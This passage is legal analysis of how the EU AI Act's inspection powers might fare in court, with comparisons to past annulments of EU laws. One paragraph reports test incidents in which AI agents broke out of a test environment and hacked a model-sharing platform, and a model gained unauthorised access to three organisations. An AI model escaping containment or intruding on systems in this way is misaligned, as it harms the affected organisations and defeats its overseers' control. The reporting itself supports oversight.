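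Inspectors can open a data set without a court's prior approval. As in the competition cases, they are investigating a company rather than the people in the records, so court review afterwards is easier to defend. National data protection authorities also independently supervise national inspectors, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the Commission. For AI in policing and migration, the market surveillance authority must be a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

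People whose data inspectors read are unlikely to bring a case. In *État luxembourgeois v B*, the Court held that the artist and other people mentioned in the information did not need a direct right to challenge the order, because they had other remedies, such as contesting a later tax decision. A patient whose record an inspector has read receives no later decision to contest. The company does not have to tell patients either, because the GDPR does not count authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry among the "recipients" whom people have a right to know about. The patients' best argument under Article 47 is that they have no later decision to contest and no right to be told.

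The courts probably would not strike down Article 74 over inspectors' access to training data. Unlike the registers of company owners, training sets are not opened to the public, and judges can read "full access" in light of Article 78, which limits officials to strictly necessary data. A particular demand for data is much more vulnerable to challenge than Article 74 itself.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

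Article 4a permits companies and public bodies, rather than inspectors, to use sensitive personal data to counter bias. A bank, for example, cannot easily find out whether its software unfairly rejects Roma applicants unless it knows which applicants are Roma. Organisations may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities wanted lawmakers to keep the standard of strict necessity and to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final text largely follows them on the standard but sets a lower threshold for harm. The bias need only be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, which would cover almost any biased tool that makes decisions about people.

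The permission would probably survive a Charter challenge because it serves equality under Article 21 and comes with strict safeguards. Its weakness is that each organisation decides for itself whether the processing is strictly necessary, and nobody checks in advance.

The safeguards also conflict with the inspectors' powers. Article 4a bars "other parties" from accessing the data, while Article 74 gives authorities access to the full testing data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but the AI Office can order a company to keep data. Inspectors could avoid both conflicts by checking the records of the processing, or by watching the company rerun a test before it deletes the data. If they insisted on a copy, a person whose religion or illness appeared in it could cite the Act's own safeguard against them.

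### One demand, two versions

Suppose in 2029 a national authority receives complaints that a program for ranking emergency patients puts women over 65 with chest pain too far down the queue. The company trained the program on two million patient records. The authority orders the company to deliver a complete copy of those records within ten days, "to assess compliance with the AI Act".

The company would have good objections. The order's stated purpose is too vague. It covers all patients although the suspicion concerns only one group, which is the fault the Court found in the Latvian case. A copy would also create a second store of medical records that somebody could steal. The authority would rely on the words "full access", but access does not have to mean a copy, and Article 78 allows the authority to ask only for what is strictly necessary.

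A more careful authority could proceed like this:

1. **State the suspicion.** The order names the group, the symptom and the duty that the company may have broken.
2. **Start with documents.** The authority reads the description of the data and the company's own test results.
3. **Query remotely.** Inspectors send questions to the database, such as how many women over 65 had chest pain and how often doctors marked them as urgent. They get totals back, and the system refuses to answer about very small groups.
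4. **Take a sample.** If the totals look odd, the inspectors draw a random sample with names removed, and a doctor checks whether the urgency labels are right.
5. **Use a secure room.** Two named inspectors read the sample on the company's premises, or on a terminal that does not allow copying. An independent person keeps the log.
6. **Delete and report.** The authority keeps its findings and destroys its notes on individual patients.

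The sample can be small. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the authority needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,825 records. The size of the whole set hardly affects this number. Two such samples, one of older women with chest pain and one of other patients, come to 3,650 records, or 0.18% of the data. If a judge asked whether the authority could have used milder means, it would have a good answer, because it would leave the other 99.8% of records unread.

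Sampling does not suit every investigation. If ten of the two million records contained something illegal, a sample of 3,650 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them, so the authority would have to search the whole set remotely. Inspectors also have to draw the sample themselves, because a dishonest company could pick flattering records. The company could also connect them to a cleaned-up database, but they can guard against that by comparing the database with a digital fingerprint the company made of its data when it trained the program.

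The Act already protects the secrets of police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk systems themselves, by keeping the technical documentation on their premises, where inspectors go to read it. Patients' records seem to deserve at least as much protection.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler says that the supervisors had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office also opened channels for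 complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The Commission's tone hardened after two incidents became known that summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model from the AI developer Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

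By October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

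Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's case would be stronger if the developer had already released the model, because the duty to assess systemic risks would then apply to it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an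 agent's escape from a closed test does not easily fit that description.

The first lawsuit over the AI Office's powers may be decided on the research exemption, without reaching the Charter. EU judges often decide cases on the narrowest ground, and a developer that won on the exemption would not need a plea of illegality. A company also cannot challenge a request it is free to decline. The Charter arguments would become central if the Commission ordered a developer to give inspectors access to its model weights with logging switched off, because the developer could sue immediately and ask the court to suspend the order.

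## What happened after laws were struck down, from 2011 to 2026

Winning a case in the EU courts does not always end the practice the claimant objected to. The table tracks seven EU measures that the judges struck down, wholly or in part, between 2011 and 2025. The brackets show how old each measure was when the judges ruled and how long its replacement took.

| Measure | Adopted | Struck down | Effects kept | Replacement | What changed in substance |
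|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' opt-out from unisex premiums (*Test-Achats*) | 13 December 2004 | 1 March 2011 (6 years 2 months) | Until 21 December 2012 | None needed | Insurers had to stop pricing new contracts by sex |
| Data Retention Directive | 15 March 2006 | 8 April 2014 (8 years) | No | None by early December 2026 (over 12 years 7 months) | The EU-wide duty to store phone records ended; many national duties did not |
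| Safe Harbour | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 (15 years 2 months) | No | Privacy Shield, 12 July 2016 (9 months) | American assurances on surveillance, an ombudsperson, yearly reviews |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 (4 years) | No | Data Privacy Framework, 10 July 2023 (almost 3 years) | New limits on surveillance, a review court instead of the ombudsperson |
| Public access to registers of company owners | 30 May 2018 | 22 November 2022 (4 years 5 months) | No | Directive of 31 May 2024 (18 months) | Access only for people with a legitimate interest |
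| Identity-card regulation | 20 June 2019 | 21 March 2024 (4 years 9 months) | Until replaced, or 31 December 2026 at the latest | Council regulation of 12 June 2025 (almost 15 months) | Cards still carry fingerprints |
| Supervisory-fee decisions for Meta and TikTok | November 2023 | 10 September 2025 (about 1 year 10 months) | Up to 12 months once the judgments were final | The Commission promised a delegated act and new decisions | The duty to pay stayed; the method of counting users needs a different kind of act |

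The median age of the laws when they were struck down was 4 years 9 months. Lawmakers signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, so its provisions would reach that age in March 2029. This gives a rough idea of when a court might strike down a provision, but not of how likely that is, because the table leaves out every law that survived.

Where laws were replaced, it took between nine months and three years. Work on the fastest replacement was already under way, because the Commission had been renegotiating Safe Harbour with the United States since the Snowden disclosures. Existing work also helped after the 2022 ruling on lawyers' duties under the tax directive, when lawmakers corrected the text in ten months by adding the change to a tax bill that the Commission had proposed on the day of the judgment.

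Only two of the seven rulings clearly stopped what the claimants had complained about. Insurers gave up separate prices for men and women, and the public lost open access to the registers. In the other cases, Europeans' data still goes to the United States, platforms still pay fees, and many governments still make companies store phone records.

### Striking down only a part

Judges can remove one provision and leave the rest of a law standing only if the rest can work without it and keeps its substance. The unisex premium rule worked without the opt-out. In the Safe Harbour case, the judges found two of the decision's articles invalid and then struck down the whole decision, because the other articles could not be separated from those two.

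The 2000 ruling on tobacco advertising most clearly shows the limit on annulling only part of a law. The judges thought the EU could lawfully have banned some advertising, such as ads in magazines sold across borders. They still annulled the whole directive, because narrowing the ban to its lawful part would have meant rewriting it, which is the lawmakers' job.

The courts can also declare a provision invalid only "in so far as" it does something. They struck down the farm subsidy rule only for natural persons, and the tax rule only for lawyers. The text stays the same, but officials can no longer apply it to those people. This may be the more practical remedy for the AI Act, since a court could hold a power invalid in so far as it lets inspectors copy patients' records without prior approval.

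When judges strike down an amendment, the older wording comes back. After they struck down the 2018 change to the ownership registers, the 2015 rule on legitimate interest applied again at once. The AI Omnibus is also an amendment, so striking down its changes could bring back parts of the 2024 Act.

### Keeping the effects for a time

The second paragraph of Article 264 TFEU allows the Court to keep some effects of an act it has declared void. The article was written for direct actions, but the Court also uses it in cases referred by national courts. The Court may preserve only the effects the act had before the ruling, or it may keep the act in force until lawmakers replace it.

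The Court left the identity card regulation in effect temporarily because it feared serious consequences for many citizens if the regulation stopped applying immediately. It allowed up to 2 years and 9 months for a replacement, according to the operative part of the judgment reproduced in FRA's *RL v Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024). The Council took about half that time.

Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that the fee decisions may stay in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. If neither side appealed, the judgments became final about 20 November 2025, and the 12 months ended about 20 November 2026.

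The Court refused to do this in *Schrems II*. It reasoned that ending Privacy Shield would leave no legal vacuum, because Article 49 of the GDPR already allows transfers without an adequacy decision in certain situations, such as when a person explicitly consents or a contract with them requires the transfer. Those exceptions suit a traveller booking a hotel in Chicago better than a company that stores all its customer records in America. The judges evidently considered whether the law still contained rules for transfers, not whether businesses could easily operate under them.

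The Court of Justice also gave lawmakers no extra time to repair the Data Retention Directive, although the Advocate General had proposed suspending the effects of its invalidity while they did so.

The Court has never stated a general rule that explains all these outcomes, but there is a pattern. It tends to keep an act in force when the fault lies in how the institutions adopted it, as with the identity cards and the fees. It is less willing to do so when the content breaches the Charter, because keeping the effects would prolong the breach. *Test-Achats* is the exception, since the Court let insurers go on discriminating for almost 22 months. In *Kadi* (2008), a sanctions case, it kept an asset freeze in place for up to three months despite a breach of fundamental rights. The breach was largely procedural, and Kadi could otherwise have moved his money before the Council corrected it.

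### What national courts may do

A national court has less freedom to keep its own country's surveillance law in force after finding it contrary to EU law. In the *La Quadrature du Net* cases, Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether it could temporarily keep the Belgian data retention law in force to avoid legal uncertainty and protect investigations. The Court of Justice said it could not, because only the Court of Justice can suspend the precedence of EU law over national law, and only in exceptional cases.

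The Court had been more lenient a year earlier in a case about two Belgian nuclear reactors at Doel. Lawmakers had extended the reactors' working lives without the environmental assessment that EU law required. The Court held that a national judge could keep the law in force for as long as strictly necessary if the alternative was a genuine and serious threat of power cuts. In the later case, it explained that the two situations differed because authorities can still carry out a missing environmental assessment, but nobody can undo the storage of a person's movements.

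A national law on live face recognition would count as a surveillance law under that distinction. If a judge found it incompatible with the Charter, the police would have to stop relying on it, even if parliament needed a year to write a better one.

The prosecutions may still survive. National law mainly determines whether a criminal court can use unlawfully obtained evidence. But EU law requires judges to exclude it if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a technical field the judges do not know, and it is likely to strongly influence their findings. Graham Dwyer won his argument about Irish phone records at the EU Court of Justice in 2022, but Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his murder conviction in July 2024.

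### What filled the gaps

After the 2014 ruling, each government set its own rules on phone records. Britain's parliament passed a new storage law 100 days later, after four days of debate. Belgium is now on its third law. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (2026) that Belgian judges annulled the first two after the Luxembourg rulings of 2014 and 2020. They say the third, from 2022, supposedly targets particular areas, but its criteria cover almost the whole country. The Belgian Constitutional Court accepted the area-based part in 2024, so the pending case in Luxembourg does not test it.

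In *Towards new EU data retention rules*, González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) report that national rules vary widely. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general storage duty for criminal investigations and rely on what companies keep for their own business or on orders to preserve specific data. In Italy, they report, companies in effect keep traffic data for 72 months for some serious crimes, three times the maximum under the old directive. A 2020 comparison of ten countries found that all ten kept a phone's location at the start of a call, but only six kept it at the end.

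In 2020, Parliament asked the Commission to take governments to court if they had not repealed the laws that implemented the invalidated directive. Campaigners were still asking for such cases in 2025.

When the Court struck down Safe Harbour, and again after *Schrems II* in 2020, companies could turn to standard contractual clauses to transfer data to America. National regulators gave companies until the end of January 2016 to adjust to the first ruling before they would consider coordinated enforcement, but offered no grace period after the second. The Commission issued modernised clauses on 4 June 2021, under 11 months after *Schrems II*. These oblige the American recipient to examine each government demand for data and to challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it unlawful, which gave Europeans some extra protection.

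Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access to their ownership registers within days of the ruling, and journalists lost a tool they had been using lawfully. The 2024 directive treats journalists, campaign groups and academics as having a legitimate interest in access if their work relates to money laundering or terrorist financing, and it requires registers to recognise one another's checks of that interest. Governments had until 10 July 2026, 3 years and 7 months after the ruling, to put the access rules into national law.

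### The long wait for a new data retention law

The Commission began to prepare a successor to the Data Retention Directive in June 2023, when it set up an expert group on police access to data. The group favoured a common EU law. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised an impact assessment that year. It then moved the target to early 2026, but had not published the assessment when the Parliament's researchers reported in July. On 20 November 2026 Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

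Nearly all governments said in 2025 that they supported new EU rules or were open to them, so lack of demand does not explain the delay. Some want the storage periods to be minimums that each country may exceed, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. Others think the EU should settle for what the Court has allowed. Even the Dutch government, which has no storage law, now wants an EU one to end the legal uncertainty at home.

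The Court of Justice may change the task before the Commission finishes it. Advocate General Szpunar has proposed that the Court accept blanket storage if companies keep the types of data apart. That would allow much of what lawmakers have hesitated to propose since 2014. Berthélémy and Lund explain that he was partly responding to practical problems. Companies now have to hold several overlapping sets of records, one for each purpose, which creates its own risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy and Lund accept that the system is messy but blame the exceptions that the Court has added since 2020.

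Lawmakers are not obliged to fill such a gap. Article 266 TFEU requires an institution to do what is necessary to comply with a judgment, which can mean doing nothing. One academic has argued that abandoning data storage altogether could breach the state's duty to protect life. Others answer that the state has no duty to store data, and Mildebrath and González Vidal consider the point unsettled.

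### If an exception for live face recognition fell

If the Court removed the exception that lets police scan crowds for people suspected of listed offences, the ban would cover those searches too. The exceptions for victims and imminent threats would remain. National laws that allowed searches for suspects would conflict with Article 5, and judges would have to set them aside. The same national authorities would supervise the police.

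As with insurance, no repair would be legally necessary, but governments that wanted the exception back would need a new act. The AI Omnibus is the best measure of how fast one can pass. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025, and the amendments were in force by late July 2026, about eight months later. A bill to restore police face recognition would meet more resistance than one to postpone deadlines, since the Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live identification without these exceptions. Eighteen months, as with the registers, seems more realistic.

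The police could instead search recordings of the same crowd from the first day. The ruling could therefore have rather little practical effect, much as contractual clauses limited the effect of *Schrems II*.

The worse outcome for critics would be if the court found that the exceptions cannot be separated from the ban and struck down both. Live systems would then be lawful under the AI Act, subject to its high-risk rules from December 2027, and the police data directive would be the main restraint on them until lawmakers acted.

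### If the AI Office's inspection powers fell

The damage from a ruling here would depend on which text the court struck down. The least serious case would be a fault in the Commission's own implementing regulation, for example in the rule that lets evaluators have a developer's logging switched off. The Commission could rewrite that rule without a new law, and the judges might keep the old version in force for up to a year, as they did with the fees.

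If the courts struck down the power to enter offices, the AI Office could still demand information in writing and would keep its separate powers over general-purpose models. It would lose little power over developers whose engineers and servers are outside the EU.

Losing the whole of Article 75a would be more serious. Companies would still have the same duties, but the AI Office would have few ways to check compliance in the systems it supervises. National authorities could not simply take over, because the AI Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for most of those systems. If the judges struck out all the amended supervision rules, the 2024 text would return, and the AI Office would again have the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. If they removed only Article 75a, the AI Office would have hardly any supervisory powers until lawmakers passed a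 new article, which might take between eight and 18 months.

Fines and orders already issued would mostly stand. In *AssiDomän Kraft* (1999), the Court held that the Commission did not have to reconsider the fines of Swedish wood pulp producers who had not gone to court, even though other companies in the same cartel case had won. A developer that missed the two-month deadline to go to court would probably be in the same position.

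### If the whole Act fell

The whole Act would most plausibly fall if the Court found that the internal market article could not serve as its legal basis. The GDPR, the police data directive, the Digital Services Act and the safety rules for products such as medical devices would remain, each with its existing supervisors. Supervisors could still act against AI systems under these laws. In 2023, before there was an AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

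The AI Office would survive, because the Commission created it by a separate decision in January 2024. But it would lose its powers over general-purpose models, and no other authority has equivalent powers. Nobody could require a developer to assess whether a model might escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon, though developers might continue to do so voluntarily.

The Act's bar on national restrictions would disappear too, so governments could write their own rules. Italy already has an AI law, passed in September 2025. The likely result is differing national rules, as happened after the Data Retention Directive was struck down.

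When a law has the wrong legal basis, the Court tends to keep it in effect while lawmakers replace it. After the tobacco ruling, lawmakers took 2 years and 7 months to pass a narrower directive, which would just fit into the 2 years and 9 months that the Court allowed for replacing the identity card law. The AI Act took longer, at 3 years and 2 months from proposal to publication. If the judges decided that the EU could regulate AI in this way only by unanimous agreement, a single government could block the replacement permanently.

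### Does litigation weaken oversight or improve it?

Officials who have to work with the results of these rulings tend to stress the problems that follow. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, reported in 2025 that uncertainty since the Data Retention Directive was struck down still hinders investigations, because companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. Telecoms operators complain that their duties differ between countries and are legally doubtful. AI supervisors could face the same uncertainty. A developer under investigation has an incentive to argue that the power used against it will soon be struck down, and a small national authority may prefer to wait for the EU Court of Justice to rule.

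Berthélémy and Lund argue that governments lost in court, did not comply, and then used the resulting confusion as a reason to relax the standard. They note that Szpunar had successfully urged the Court to be more "pragmatic" once before, in *Hadopi*, because member states were not applying its rulings. If they are right, years of successful lawsuits can end with weaker protection, because judges give way when governments keep ignoring their rulings. The sequence of events largely supports them, although *Hadopi* concerned less revealing data than most of the earlier cases.

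Others treat a ruling as a set of requirements for the next law. Europe's data protection regulators support a common data storage regime provided that it keeps strictly to the case law. In 2023 the Parliament used the same rulings to draw up standards for government use of spyware, a technology the judges had not been asked about. In 2022 Christakis, Propp and Swire worked out how an American complaints system could answer the objections in *Schrems II*, and the review court that followed was a clear improvement on the earlier ombudsperson.

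The tobacco advertising and farm subsidy cases are better evidence, because lawmakers later restored most of what the Court had struck down. Germany also challenged the narrower advertising ban, but the Court upheld it in 2006. In 2013 the EU again required governments to publish the names of people who receive farm money. This time it exempted those who receive very small sums and explained its choice at length in the preamble, an explanation the judges had found missing in 2010.

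Governments' answers to a 2025 survey support Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak's worry that such repairs may only add procedure. The governments proposed stronger security, strict access rules and better complaints procedures instead of committing to the targeted storage that the Court requires. Some members of the Commission's expert group also suggested targeting access instead of storage. The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of legal experts, said this would contradict the Court's rulings.

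That criticism has less force against inspections of AI companies. People object to mass surveillance because it covers everyone, and no procedure can change that. An inspector who opens one company's training data is checking that company, and better procedure, such as stating a suspicion, taking a sample and having a third party keep a log, removes most of what a patient or a developer could reasonably object to. A ruling that forced the AI Office to work this way would make its powers easier to defend.

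The two measures in the table that most resemble AI oversight, the registers and the fees, also ended up usable after the court rulings. But two cases are not many, and the registers took more than three years to recover. The greater risk may come from repairing the law, because a new bill gives governments and companies that want a weaker text another chance to push for one. When lawmakers last reopened the AI Act, in a package that the Commission presented as a way to cut businesses' costs, they postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months.
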